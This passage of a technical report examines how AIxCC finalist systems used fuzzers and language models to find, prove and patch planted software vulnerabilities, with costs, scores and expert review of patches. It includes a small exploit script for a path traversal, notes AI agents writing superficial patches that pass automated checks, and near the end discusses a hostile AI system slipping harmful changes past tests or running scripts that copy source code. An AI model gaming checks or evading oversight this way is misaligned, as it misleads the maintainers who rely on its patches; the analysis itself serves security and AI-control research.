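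Dividing the total by distinct results gives about $6,600 for each planted vulnerability found and $8,300 for each one patched. These figures overstate what a user would pay, because they include seven systems doing the same work. Buttercup spent $39,600, or about $2,100 for each of its 19 patches. This per-patch figure is perhaps the fairest simple comparison with a bounty, and it may still be cheap for a tested repair. But it leaves out the years of engineering behind the system, the harnesses the organisers supplied, and the time a maintainer would need to review each patch.

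## How did the finalists split bug finding between language models and program analysis?

Language models were the main addition since 2016, but all seven finalists also ran conventional fuzzers to find bugs. Zhang and colleagues describe two routes to a proof of vulnerability (PoV). In one, a fuzzer searches for bugs and a model helps it, mostly by writing starting inputs. In the other, a model reads the source code, picks out a suspicious place and tries to write the triggering input itself. Five teams used both routes, while BugBuster and Lacrosse relied on their fuzzers for PoVs.

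### Helping the fuzzer

Before the contest, five teams collected seeds from GitHub and public fuzzing projects. When a task arrived, their systems matched the collections to the task's harnesses, for instance by measuring how much code the seeds reached or by comparing file formats.

Buttercup brought no such collection and used a language model to write its seeds. At the start of a task, the model read the harness to work out what kind of input it took. Later, the model wrote inputs to get the fuzzer past places where it was stuck, concentrating on functions at the edge of the code already covered. In 2016, Driller used symbolic execution to get its fuzzer unstuck. That method's solver gives an exact answer but needs a formula for everything the program has done to the input so far. A language model can work from the code of the check that is blocking the fuzzer and guess an input that passes,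 which the harness can quickly test.

Six of the seven teams used models to make seeds. Most had the model write a Python script to generate them, probably because many file formats contain lengths, checksums or compressed data. A model writing such a file byte by byte has to get all of these right, whereas a script can calculate them.

Unlike a seed, which is a single example, a grammar describes a whole format. A fuzzer that has one can replace an entire record with another and still produce a valid file, whereas flipping random bits would usually break it. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell all used language models to write such descriptions. Atlantis used its own language, Testlang; RoboDuck used decoders written in Python; and Artiphishell used grammars for Nautilus, an existing fuzzer.

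A dictionary is a list of strings, such as the keywords of a file format, that a fuzzer can insert into its inputs. Four teams generated dictionaries automatically. Atlantis used a language model to do so, and *ATLANTIS* describes dictionaries made for individual functions. The other three teams extracted the strings from the source code with conventional tools.

### Changing the fuzzer itself

Team Atlanta built Atlantis as an ensemble, on the principle that any technique was worth including if it found something the others missed. Atlantis had separate bug-finding modules for C, for Java and for both languages together, and the modules shared seeds.

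Atlantis was the only finalist to use symbolic execution, which had been central to both Mayhem and Mechanical Phish. For C, its team built on SymCC, which compiles symbolic execution into the program instead of interpreting each instruction, and for Java it wrote an engine from scratch. The other teams may have decided that a model could get a fuzzer past most obstacles with much less engineering, since symbolic execution of real programs has to handle the files, threads and libraries that DARPA had kept out of DECREE.

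Atlantis and BugBuster also used directed fuzzing, which favours inputs that bring the fuzzer closer to a chosen piece of code. Atlantis measured the distance to the target. BugBuster used program slicing, which works out what code can affect whether the program reaches a dangerous operation, and recorded coverage only along those paths. Zhang and colleagues found no delta-scan bug that only these two systems discovered, although directed fuzzing should suit delta scans, where the system knows which lines have changed.

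Artiphishell used a language model to change what its fuzzer counted as progress. The model added IJON-style annotations to the source code. IJON is a research tool that lets a fuzzer treat changes in a chosen variable as new coverage. In Driller's example of a check on a four-byte number, an annotation that counted correct bytes would make the fuzzer keep an input that got three bytes right.

BugBuster is the best example of a system that put fuzzing first. Its team preferred simple, stable tools and used models only for supporting tasks such as making seeds, which cost about $1,100 for the whole final. According to *ATLANTIS*, BugBuster found 41 vulnerabilities, two fewer than Atlantis. RoboDuck found 34, while Buttercup, FuzzingBrain and Artiphishell found 28 each. BugBuster led RoboDuck and Buttercup partly because it kept running after they had largely stopped, but its total is still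 impressive for a system that used models so little.

### Looking for bugs by reading code

Model-driven bug finding usually begins with a list of *bug candidates*, places in the code that might be vulnerable. RoboDuck's whole design was based on this list, which came from language models and Infer, a static analyser. In a delta scan, two model agents read the change in parallel, one in full and the other without the files that the compiler would not use.

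A large project can produce far more candidates than a system can investigate, so RoboDuck ranked them using *log probabilities*. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next. If it must answer yes or no to whether a function is vulnerable, the probability of "yes" can serve as a rough confidence score, and the model writes one word instead of a page of reasoning. Even if the scores are wrong in absolute terms, they can still put the candidates in a useful order. Artiphishell and Lacrosse ranked theirs by combining weighted votes from several models or tools.

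RoboDuck, Atlantis and Artiphishell then split the task of writing an input between two agents. One tried to make the program reach the suspicious code, and the other tried to trigger the bug there. The agents could run the program, see which parts had executed and inspect it in a debugger. Splitting the task lets the system check partial progress, since coverage shows whether an input reached the suspicious code even when nothing crashed.

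Unlike finalists that kept a list of suspected bugs, Buttercup used its model to identify where the bug might be while writing an input to trigger it. Lacrosse made a list but used it to write patches without a proof of vulnerability.

FuzzingBrain took a much simpler approach to engineering. Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, describe ten strategies for finding proofs, each a separate Python program, running alongside libFuzzer, a standard fuzzer. The basic strategy for a delta scan works like this:

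1. The system sends a model the code change and the source of the harness, with advice about the errors that the sanitizers can detect. The prompt states that the change introduces a vulnerability and asks for a Python script that creates a triggering input.
2. The system runs the script and passes the resulting file to the harness.
3. If a sanitizer reports an error, the system has a proof.
4. If not, the system sends back part of the program's output and a summary of the functions and branches that ran, with three lines of source code on either side. The model then tries again.
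5. After five failed attempts, the system moves on to another model. It has five to choose from, and each strategy stops after 30 minutes by default.

The statement in step 1 was sometimes false, because several challenges had no planted bug. This did little harm, since the sanitizer would not confirm a vulnerability that did not exist, but the system still spent resources on the failed attempts.

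The more elaborate strategies varied the prompt. One had the model create five inputs at a time. Others added the full source of every changed function, or went through common kinds of weakness one by one, 10 for C and 15 for Java. Another listed up to 20 chains of function calls leading from the harness to the changed code and prompted the model for an input that would follow each one. If every attempt failed, it put all of the chains in one final prompt.

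The language model determined the contents of the input and could revise its hypothesis about the bug, but ordinary code controlled what information the model received, how many attempts it had and what happened next.

In a full scan, there is no code change to help locate the bug. FuzzingBrain first used static analysis to list the functions that a harness could reach, which typically cut the number from thousands to something manageable, and then had models rank them. Its team had simplified almost everything else but could not leave the static analysis to a model. Sheng and colleagues say this analysis was difficult and time-consuming to build. After many problems with speed and correctness, they wrote two customised frameworks, one for C and C++ and one for Java.

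### A path traversal hidden by encoding

Apache Commons Compress is a Java library that reads archives such as ZIP files. One of the bugs planted in it was a path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. Zhang and colleagues list it among the bugs that URL encoding hid from the fuzzer. The repair decoded the path before cleaning it up instead of afterwards.

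A simplified version shows the difficulty. Suppose a program handles each file name in an archive in three steps:

1. It rejects the name if it contains `../`, which means "go up one folder".
2. It decodes any URL encoding. In this encoding, a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits stands for one character, so `%2f` is a slash.
3. It opens the file at the resulting path.

The name `..%2fnotes.txt` passes the check because it doesn't contain `../`. The decoder then turns it into `../notes.txt`, and the program opens a file outside its folder.

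A fuzzer can discover that percent signs matter, because they cause code in the decoder to run. But `%2f`, an encoded slash, and `%41`, an encoded letter A, take the same path through that code. Coverage therefore doesn't guide the fuzzer toward the slash, and the fuzzer has to put the right code next to two dots by luck. Six five-character spellings would work, so a blind guess at any given position has about one chance in 180 billion. A mutation can also ruin the archive, because a ZIP file records the length of each name and inserting characters makes that number wrong. Adding `..%2f` to the fuzzer's dictionary would help a great deal, but somebody would have to foresee the need for it.

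A model that reads the three steps can see that the check comes too early. It might write this script:

```python
import zipfile

with zipfile.ZipFile("x.bin", "w") as archive:
    archive.writestr("..%2fnotes.txt", "test")
```

Python's ZIP library fills in the lengths and checksums. The system runs the script and gives `x.bin` to the harness, which passes it to the code under test. A path traversal doesn't corrupt memory, so a Java sanitizer has to watch operations such as opening a file and report any attempt to use a forbidden path. The system uses that report as proof of the vulnerability.

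The first script may fail, perhaps because the harness expects an extra byte at the start of the file, so the program rejects the archive before decoding any names. The coverage summary would show that the decoder never ran, and the model could correct the script.

Points for a proof depend on whether the input works, not on the quality of the model's explanation, so it is fairly safe to use a model that is often wrong.

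### When an attempt fails

A model's failed attempts to trigger a bug can still help a fuzzer. The model may produce a valid archive with an encoded path in the wrong place, or an input that reaches the vulnerable function with a number slightly too small. Starting from that input, the fuzzer may need only a few mutations to trigger the bug.

When a model-written input didn't cause an immediate crash, FuzzingBrain saved it in a folder that libFuzzer also used for seeds. Sheng and colleagues say that such inputs are often close to ones that work. The strategies produced so many that the system had to clear the folder regularly by deleting every file more than ten minutes old. Most fuzzers instead keep a seed for as long as it reaches code that no other seed does. FuzzingBrain's rule is cruder but gives the fuzzer a steady supply of the models' latest attempts.

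All five teams that used both routes passed the models' inputs to their fuzzers. Only Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell also passed information from the fuzzers back to the models. Their fuzzers reported coverage, and when a fuzzer reached suspicious code without triggering a bug, the system could give the input that reached the code to the agent responsible for exploiting it. *ATLANTIS* calls the step from reaching the code to triggering the bug the "last mile", and the Java part of Atlantis had a dedicated component for it, ExpKit.

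The arrangement resembles the loop in Driller, with a model in place of the solver. But Driller used its solver only when the fuzzer was stuck, while FuzzingBrain ran its model strategies in parallel with the fuzzer, so a model could find a bug before the fuzzer had made any progress.

### What a fuzzer could find alone

A system could have missed a bug in the final because its methods were too weak or because it had run out of disk space. Zhang and colleagues used their laboratory run of an ordinary parallel fuzzer as a baseline to distinguish between these causes.

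The fuzzer came from Atlantis and used the final's settings. A run ended early if it had found every planted bug it could reach, and the researchers counted a bug as found if any of the three runs detected it. The runs took 8,906 CPU-hours in total, or about one core running for a year.

| Planted bugs | C | Java | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found by the fuzzer alone | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by finalists | 8 | 14 | 22 |
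| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 23 | 63 |

DARPA's count of 54 planted bugs found in the final implies that the finalists missed two that the fuzzer could find.

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the fuzzer's poor result in Java. The inputs often had to follow elaborate rules, as XML documents do. Many of the bugs made a program run too long or use too much memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The standard seeds were also worse for the Java projects than for the C projects.

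The result in C probably overstates the fuzzer's ability. Many of the bugs it found were in Wireshark, systemd and the proxy program shadowsocks, where the organisers had made bugs easy to trigger in order to test patching and the handling of duplicates.

The finalists' additional methods helped most in delta scans, which contained 15 of the 22 bugs that only finalists found but fewer than half of all the planted bugs. A plain fuzzer ignores the code change, while a model can read it and target the altered lines. The changes with a planted bug were also short, at 163 to 1,407 lines, whereas some changes without one were much longer, including one of more than a million lines. The result is therefore good evidence that models can find a bug in a small, suspicious change, and weaker evidence that they can do so in a large one.

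In two of the delta scans, both in the file-transfer program curl, the path to the bug went through a function pointer, where the program chooses which function to call while running. Such paths are hard to trace with static analysis, but at least one system still found each bug.

Finding other bugs depended on the format of the input. One curl bug needed a series of records, each with its type and length, and another bug required a PDF with an embedded form. In other cases, including the encoded path traversal, the obstacle was a transformation or a condition, such as compression, Unicode normalisation, a regular expression or a mathematical test.

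### How much credit the models deserve

Language models were probably responsible for most of the 22 additional finds, though comparison with the baseline can't confirm this for individual bugs. Zhang and colleagues argue that models were the most common addition to parallel fuzzing, while only a few teams improved their fuzzers in other ways. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain used little besides basic fuzzing and models, yet each found several bugs that the baseline missed. The evidence is clearest for Buttercup and FuzzingBrain, because neither had prepared seeds beforehand.

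The same evidence also supports the fuzzing-first approach. Six systems each found between seven and 16 of the bugs that the baseline missed. Lacrosse had only one successful proof, so BugBuster must be among the six. BugBuster found these bugs without having a model write a proof directly, although models wrote some of its seeds. It also used collected seeds, dictionaries and directed fuzzing, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

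The points for PoVs in each language show a similar split. These figures include the accuracy multiplier.

| System | C | Java |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atlantis | 52.6 | 27.0 |
| BugBuster | 49.1 | 21.1 |
| Artiphishell | 31.4 | 16.5 |
| Buttercup | 31.0 | 21.3 |
| RoboDuck | 22.7 | 31.6 |
| FuzzingBrain | 22.6 | 29.7 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 0.0 |

RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, which relied heavily on language models, did best in Java, while Atlantis and BugBuster did best in C. But the order of the challenges exaggerates the difference for RoboDuck. All but one of the planted Java bugs came in the first two of the seven phases, before RoboDuck stopped making progress, and many of the C bugs came later. Atlantis would probably have done better in Java if it hadn't failed on every Java challenge based on POI.

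FuzzingBrain and BugBuster are fairer to compare because neither was among the three systems that largely stopped. BugBuster earned more than twice as many points as FuzzingBrain in C, while FuzzingBrain earned about 40% more in Java. This is consistent with the idea that fuzzing is strongest against memory errors in C and that models help most when an input has to satisfy complicated rules. However, the comparison is between two whole systems, built by different teams with different budgets.

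Computing power might also explain the finds that the baseline missed. Team Atlanta planned to use about 3,000 cores for each delta scan, while the baseline had 16 for each harness. Longer runs or better seeds might also have let the baseline find more. Extra cores would probably not have helped much with an encoded path, but they could explain some of the other finds. The baseline did have an advantage, though, because it ran only on harnesses that could reach a planted bug.

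Even complete logs might not show which technique found a particular bug. If a model writes an input that almost causes a crash and a fuzzer changes one byte to trigger it, the bug will be logged as the fuzzer's. The same problem affected Mayhem, whose symbolic executor often supplied the input from which the fuzzer triggered a bug. The best test would be to run all the techniques on one platform and switch them off one at a time under equal budgets. Zhang and colleagues did not attempt this because the systems are large, built very differently and expensive to run.

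### The bugs that got away

Of the seven planted bugs that neither the finalists nor the baseline found, two were in curl. Triggering one required an input that produced the right value after a series of bit shifts and XOR operations. The other involved AES encryption and Base64 encoding. To reach such a bug, a model has to work backwards through every step without a mistake, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for checking the intermediate results could help. The first bug looks suitable for symbolic execution, since solvers are usually good at reversing shifts and XOR, but Atlantis, the only finalist with a symbolic execution engine, missed it.

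The other five were in Java. For these, Zhang and colleagues point to a harness for extracting text from PDFs with the PDFBox library, which could reach six planted bugs. Four made the program run for too long, and two made it use too much memory. The timeouts produced nearly identical crash reports, so a system could easily count several bugs as one. One timeout was also so easy to trigger that a fuzzer kept hitting it and could not reach the bugs behind it.

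A programmer in this position might temporarily disable the faulty code and continue testing. The finalists could all write patches, but none used a temporary patch to let its fuzzer continue.

Systems also missed bugs that their fuzzers should have found easily. A bug in systemd crashed the program only on the second run with the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran it only once and discarded a valid proof when the program didn't crash. In the video decoder dav1d, the planted bug was an integer overflow that AddressSanitizer doesn't detect. Several teams had included the right sanitizer, but only Buttercup handled the bug correctly. In shadowsocks, five separate buffer overflows occurred in one function and differed only in their line numbers, so systems that grouped crashes by function treated them as duplicates.

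Some failures happened before the search for bugs began. A libavif challenge started its fuzzer in an unusual way, and the PDFBox challenges came with their own copy of the Java fuzzer, which replaced the one the systems had installed. An engineer could diagnose these ordinary problems by reading an error message, but Zhang and colleagues note that no team had tried using a language model to deal with them. The finalists used models to reason about the software under test but relied on fixed code to set up and run the fuzzer, and that code could not adapt to projects with an unusual setup.

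## What do a proof of vulnerability and a tested patch establish?

The AIxCC organisers only had to run a proof of vulnerability (PoV) to check it. If the program crashed when the harness ran the input, the bug existed, whether a fuzzer or a language model had produced that input. A patch is harder to check because it also has to work on inputs that nobody has tried.

The two claims have different logical forms. A PoV shows that

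there is an input *x* on which the program breaks a rule,

and one example settles the matter. A patch is correct only if

for every input *x*, the flaw is gone and the program otherwise behaves as it should.

A parser that reads 100 bytes has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs, and a test suite covers very few of them. If a patch passes the tests, the inputs in those tests no longer fail.

A patch that stops a PoV can leave similar bugs in place, as the proxy program shadowsocks shows. Several of its planted bugs are in the code that reads JSON, a common text format for data. When this code reaches a `t`, it checks that at least three characters remain, counting the `t`, and then compares the next three with `rue`. But `true` has four letters, so if the data stop at `tru`, the code reads one character past the end. The checks for `false` and `null` contain the same mistake. A PoV that ends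 in `tru` proves the first bug, but a patch that corrects only the check for `true` will stop that PoV and leave the other two bugs in place.

A PoV shows only that the program breaks a rule when data arrive through a particular harness. An attacker may have no way to send such data to the program in normal use, or may gain nothing from the crash. The 2016 proofs established more about what an attacker could gain, because they had to demonstrate control of two registers or leak data from the flag page.

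### Warnings that might be false

The organisers sent out 13 SARIF reports during the final, eight valid and five invalid. A system could show that a report was valid by crashing the program at the place the report described. A PoV cannot show that a report is invalid, because that requires showing that no input triggers the bug. If six hours of fuzzing produce no crash, the report may be invalid, or the fuzzer may have missed the bug.

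Zhang and colleagues found that the finalists dealt with this in three ways. Atlantis, Buttercup and FuzzingBrain relied mainly on PoVs, submitting "correct" when a PoV matched the reported location and usually submitting nothing otherwise. FuzzingBrain also had a model assess unmatched reports, but acted on the result only if the model classified the report as valid. None of the three could earn points for recognising an invalid report. Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse had a model read the code and could submit either "correct" or "incorrect". RoboDuck compared each report with its list of bug candidates, submitted "incorrect" if nothing matched, and changed its answer if evidence turned up later.

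BugBuster got 10 of the 13 reports right and Artiphishell got nine. A system that answered "correct" every time would have got eight right, so this is weak evidence that models can recognise a false warning. Thirteen reports are also too few to show which of the two systems is better.

The teams that relied on PoVs submitted fewer verdicts, and some of those were wrong. Atlantis matched PoVs to two of the invalid reports. The PoVs may have been valid, but a crash near a reported line doesn't prove that the report describes that crash. Atlantis still had to decide whether it did, and running the input again would not have helped.

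### From a crash to a candidate patch

The finalists' patching systems all followed roughly the same loop:

1. Work out the root cause. Four systems had a separate component for this, while the others left it to the model that wrote the patch.
2. Generate a patch. The model receives the sanitizer's report, searches the source code and writes a change.
3. Build the patched program.
4. Replay one or more PoVs.
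5. Run the project's own tests, which BugBuster skipped.
6. In some systems, ask a model to judge the patch or fuzz the patched program for a short time.
7. If a check fails, return the error to the model and try again.

Step 1 matters because a program often crashes far from the mistake that caused the crash. For instance, one function may free a piece of memory too early, and another may crash when it uses that memory. *Prism* (2026), a paper on one of Atlantis's patching agents, reports that the agent fixed 77 of 92 bugs from the contest. For 21 of the 92, the code that needed changing did not appear in the crash report's list of active functions. The agent fixed 13 of those 21 (62%) and 64 of the other 71 (90%).

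Several PoVs for the same bug can help locate its cause, because whatever they share is more likely to be related to it. Buttercup's analysis used up to 15 variants and RoboDuck's used up to three. Artiphishell also compared crashing runs statistically with normal ones and combined the result with warnings from static analysers.

Each check in the loop catches a different kind of faulty patch. Replaying the PoV catches a patch that misses the bug. The project's tests catch one that removes a feature, if a test uses that feature. Fuzzing the patched program can find an input close to the original PoV that still causes a crash. Artiphishell did this for five minutes, and FuzzingBrain also had a short fuzzing step. A model used as a judge can flag a patch that passes every test but looks superficial, though the judge may also be wrong. Atlantis used its judge to check whether the patch fixed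 the root cause. Artiphishell used its judge to check whether the patch was easy to bypass and whether it had side effects.

Most of the systems replayed only a few PoVs inside the loop to keep it fast, then tested the finished patch against more PoVs before submitting it.

The teams divided the work among models in different ways. Buttercup used a chain of four agents to find the cause, choose a strategy, write the patch and analyse failures. RoboDuck's main patching agent could query a second agent about the source code. BugBuster ran a single agent with 16 combinations of settings, varying the randomness of the model's output and the contents of the prompt. Lacrosse started with cheap models and moved to expensive ones if those failed. Artiphishell paired an agent with a much simpler program that prompted a model for one small change.

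### Atlantis and its eight patchers

In Atlantis, a system called PatchIsland coordinated eight patching agents. The team built six of them, and the other two, Aider and SWE-agent, were existing open-source coding agents. Among the team's agents, MultiRetrieval collects relevant code, then writes and revises patches. Vincent first works out what properties the project's code is supposed to preserve. Prism cycles between analysis, patching and evaluation.

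A central coordinator receives each crash and passes it to one of four workers. The worker runs its agents one after another until one produces a patch that builds, stops the PoV and passes the tests. *PatchIsland* calls such a patch *plausible* and reserves *correct* for a patch that fixes the cause of the crash.

The developers decided in advance what order to start the agents in, beginning with those that had most often produced correct patches during development. They had noticed that starting all the agents at once and taking the first plausible patch favoured agents that worked quickly and badly, for example by deleting the faulty function or making it return early. Such patches passed if a project had few tests. The developers also made agents running in parallel use models from different companies, so that one company's usage limit would not stop them all.

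PatchIsland also used its patches to recognise duplicate crashes. When a new PoV arrived, the coordinator ran it on the versions it had already patched. If a patch stopped the crash, the coordinator treated the PoV as another example of the same bug. A bad patch could therefore hide a separate bug. For example, a patch that catches every error of some kind might stop unrelated crashes too. In the final, the coordinator classed three PoVs as duplicates because of incorrect patches, but the developers later checked them by hand and found that all three were in fact duplicates.

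The developers later tested the system on 92 planted bugs, a larger set than the 63 in the official results. It produced plausible patches for 84. They also ran five of the agents separately, five times each. The weakest patched 72 bugs, and the best two each patched 84, as many as the whole ensemble. Together, the five agents patched 87 different bugs. The test therefore gives little reason to think that the ensemble repaired many more bugs than its best member could have with several attempts.

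The case for the ensemble is stronger on reliability. In the final, one agent failed because a code-navigation tool would not start, and another reached a usage limit, but other agents finished the patches. The coordinator had no such backup. While preparing the systemd project, it tried to read the timestamp of a broken symbolic link, a file that points to a missing file. The error stopped the whole process, and Atlantis lost its chance to patch three bugs.

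### What happened to 42 patches

Atlantis submitted 42 patches in the final, and the organisers confirmed 31 as correct. The developers reviewed them all by hand and sorted them by type of bug.

| Type of bug | Plausible patches | Correct | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted by the organisers | 28 | 27 | 1 |
| Not planted deliberately | 14 | 4 | 10 |

The second group contains zero-days and bugs the organisers accidentally created while planting others. The same agents had a success rate of 96% in one group and 29% in the other.

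*PatchIsland* attributes the incorrect patches to a lack of functional tests. The organisers had written tests for the behaviour around each planted bug, but nobody had written them for unexpected bugs. One incorrect patch stopped a crash in a JSON parsing function by catching the error at the top level and returning an empty result, but it did not repair the code that caused the crash. A test that expected real data from an unusual but valid file might have exposed the problem.

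The unplanted bugs may also have been harder to repair, and only 14 patches were for such bugs, so the tests may not explain the whole difference. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the success rate for planted bugs depended heavily on the organisers' preparation. A user with an ordinary project would be closer to the situation with unplanted bugs.

One of the four correct patches in that group was for a zero-day in PDFBox, where a loop in a document's page structure made the program call itself forever. The patch kept a record of visited pages and matched the maintainers' fix except for one blank line. The system's developers can't say whether the maintainers' fix came from their system.

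### Patching without a proof

RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse sometimes submitted a patch for a bug that they had not managed to trigger. Some flaws are easy to see in the source code but hard to reach with an input, so these patches could earn points for bugs that a system would otherwise have missed.

Without a PoV to replay, a system can only confirm that the patched program builds and passes the project's tests. The original program would normally pass both checks too, so passing them doesn't show whether the patch fixed a vulnerability or made a harmless change to code that had none. To tell the difference, the system has to rely on the model's reading of the source.

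All three systems limited the number of these patches and delayed them. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes and submitted them only if its patches for proven bugs had been doing well. FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse until 30 minutes before the deadline. Waiting gave the fuzzers time to find a PoV but reduced the patch's value, which fell from 6 points to 4.5 by the halfway point.

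Under the contest's scoring rules, an occasional guess was still worthwhile. In the earlier example, a system had earned 9.375 points from a PoV, a patch and the link between them. The link also counted as a submission, so one failed patch would have left three of the system's four submissions accurate and lowered its score by about 0.04 points. A guess at the halfway point was therefore worth submitting if it had even a 1% chance of being right. The penalty grew quickly with repeated failures, which is presumably why all three teams set limits.

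In the shadowsocks project, three systems repaired flaws they had not proved, though two of them wrote patches only in response to a PoV. They had a PoV for one of the five JSON bugs, found the same mistake elsewhere in the function, and corrected several cases together. PatchIsland's patch for `true` also repaired the checks for `false` and `null`.

Andrew Carney of DARPA suggested that finding a bug might itself help a system repair it, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). The patching failures seem to support him. Every finalist's patcher failed to fix the same seven planted Java bugs, as did both agents that Zhang and colleagues tested later. Four were infinite loops, which cause a timeout but give little information about where the program was stuck. To make up for this, PatchIsland took 30 snapshots of a hanging Java program's active functions,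 which can show where the loop is.

### Testing a patch on everybody's proofs

A system that tests a patch only against its own PoV can easily accept one that doesn't fully fix the vulnerability. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a name, and the system crashes it with a 100-byte name. If the system's patch rejects only names longer than 80 bytes, the PoV no longer works, but a 70-byte name still overflows the buffer.

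The organisers guarded against this by pooling the PoVs from all the teams, so if any other system had found the 70-byte name, the patch would have failed. The systems never saw one another's PoVs during the contest, so they could prepare for the test only by collecting varied PoVs themselves. The rules encouraged this by not penalising duplicates.

Pooling works best when several teams find different routes to a bug. If only one team finds it, or all of them find nearly identical inputs, the pool adds little. Because the pool consists of inputs that crash the original program, it can't reveal a feature that the patch has broken. The organisers had functional tests for that, and *PatchIsland*'s developers say they also reviewed the submitted patches by hand after the contest.

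### When experts read the patches

Zhang and colleagues measured how much automatic checks miss. They gave all 63 planted bugs to two agents, MultiRetrieval and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both received a working PoV and the crash report, so they only had to write the repair. Each agent had three runs per bug. MultiRetrieval could produce up to three patches in each run, and Claude Code had a matching setup.

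The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that is old by current standards. The researchers chose it because the contestants could have used it and because its training data ended in October 2024, before the organisers released the challenges.

If a patch built successfully, stopped the PoV and passed the functional tests, two experts checked whether it was semantically correct, meaning that it fixed the cause of the vulnerability and preserved the program's intended behaviour.

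| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed every automatic check | 53 | 57 |
| Wrong on manual review | 20 (38%) | 26 (46%) |
| Correct | 33 | 31 |

MultiRetrieval led on automatic checks, but the review put Claude Code ahead on correct patches. In the earlier test of PatchIsland's agents, MultiRetrieval produced plausible patches for 91% of the bugs. In this test it did so for 90%, but it produced correct patches for only 49%. The two tests used different models and somewhat different bugs, so the share of plausible patches that are correct may be different for the 84 bugs that PatchIsland patched. Still, 84 should be read as an upper limit on the number of bugs it patched correctly.

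One incorrect patch was for the archive library Apache Commons Compress. An archive can contain symbolic links, and the planted bug let a link lead to files outside the extraction folder. The right repair is to check where the link leads without changing it. The agent's patch instead rewrote relative links, such as "the file next to this one", as full paths. That stopped the attack and passed the tests, but if a user later moved the extracted folder, its links would still point to the old location.

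Several other mistakes involved programs that ran for too long. The agents tended to cap the number of times a loop could repeat, without correcting the condition that should have ended it. The program then stops in time and the PoV no longer works, but a large, legitimate document might also reach the cap, and the program could then lose part of the document's contents.

Other patches produced the wrong colours at the edges of an image, introduced a memory leak, or made part of an encoding routine unreachable. In Wireshark, an agent confused a packet's stated length with the length the program had verified. Someone who knew the project would probably have caught this, but the agent could not have learned of it from the crash report.

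Running both agents cost $341 in model calls. Reviewing their patches by hand took two person-weeks of work, which cost far more. Some of the reviewers belonged to Team Atlanta, which built MultiRetrieval, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failures.

Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the weakness in the checks remains. *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a benchmark that Shen, Li and colleagues published in September 2026. In that benchmark, judging patches only by whether the crashing input still causes a crash inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the automatic checks inflated it by a factor of 1.6 for Claude Code and 1.8 for MultiRetrieval, even though they included functional tests. According to Vaughan's headline, one in four fixes is a patch the agent had memorised. The AIxCC organisers had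 largely avoided that problem by planting new bugs.

### How accurate were the finalists' patches?

The official results give an accuracy rate for each team's patches.

| System | Patches counted | Accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atlantis | 37 | 83.8% |
| Buttercup | 24 | 79.2% |
| RoboDuck | 63 | 31.7% |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 23.3% |
| Artiphishell | 11 | 100% |
| BugBuster | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% |

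These rates depend on the scoring rules as well as on whether the patches were correct. When several patches repaired the same bugs, the organisers accepted the smallest set that covered them all, preferring narrow repairs to broad ones, and counted the rest as inaccurate. A good but redundant patch could therefore lower a team's rate. The organisers left patches that failed the functional tests out of the rates, reasoning that a system might not have access to the full tests and that a project's own testing would catch the problem.

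The low rates for RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain come mostly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. Both systems also submitted patches without PoVs, and nobody has worked out how much this lowered their rates.

Artiphishell's perfect score comes from only 11 patches. It waited at least an hour before choosing what to submit and filtered candidates strictly, and the bugs it patched may have been easier. Zhang and colleagues observe that the more accurate systems tended to test against several PoVs, fuzz the patched program, or have a model review its failures. But FuzzingBrain also fuzzed its patched programs and had the lowest rate, so none of these checks was enough by itself.

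Zhang and colleagues compare Atlantis and Buttercup, 16% to 21% of whose patches were inaccurate, with the agents in their own experiment, 38% to 46% of whose patches were wrong. The finalists' complete systems probably were better, since together they correctly patched 16 bugs that neither experimental agent could. But the comparison is rough, because the experimental agents had to attempt every bug, while a finalist normally attempted only the ones it had found, and the scoring rules affected only the finalists' figures.

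### Can a checker make an untrusted system safe?

If a checker accepts only good outputs, it should not matter who or what produced them. A user could then take outputs from a system that is often wrong, or even hostile, and throw away any that fail the check.

This argument is strong for PoVs. A model can misunderstand the code completely and still write an input that crashes the program, and anyone can rerun the input on a clean machine. The main condition is that the system cannot change the harness, the sanitizer or the machine that checks the input. The organisers met it by running the submissions themselves.

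The evidence that a patch is correct is only as strong as the tests it passed, and repeated attempts can raise the chance of submitting a wrong patch. Suppose that, for some difficult bug, each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a correct patch, a 20% chance of producing a wrong one that passes the tests, and a 70% chance of producing nothing that passes. A system that tries once will usually fail visibly, with no patch to submit. If it keeps trying until something passes, it will almost always submit a patch, but two times in three that patch will be wrong in a way the tests didn't detect.

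A hostile system would be more dangerous than a careless one because it could look for a harmful change that the tests don't cover. The error rates from the manual review came from honest mistakes, so they are weak evidence about a hostile system. Patches are short enough for a person to read, but a reviewer thinking only about the attack might mistake the altered links in Commons Compress for a sensible precaution.

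Even a perfect checker examines only the output, not what the system did to produce it. Most finalists ran Python scripts that a model had written. Such a script could create a valid PoV and also delete files or copy the source code to another machine, and the PoV would still pass. The contest dealt with this risk separately by restricting which machines and services a system could reach.

An accepted output can also do harm when used. In 2016, one team's PoVs passed the referee's test and then put the victim's program into an endless loop. A valid PoV for a zero-day also shows an attacker how to trigger the bug. For this reason, the AIxCC organisers reported the flaws to the maintainers privately, and Zhang and colleagues left the details out of their study.

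## What decided where the computing budget went?

Finding bugs, proving them and testing patches all use the same machines, so time spent fuzzing one program can't be spent repairing another. In 2025, every language model query also came out of a fixed budget. The orchestrator decides how to divide these resources, so it is the part of a CRS most likely to weigh goals against the means of reaching them.

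### Meister and Scriba

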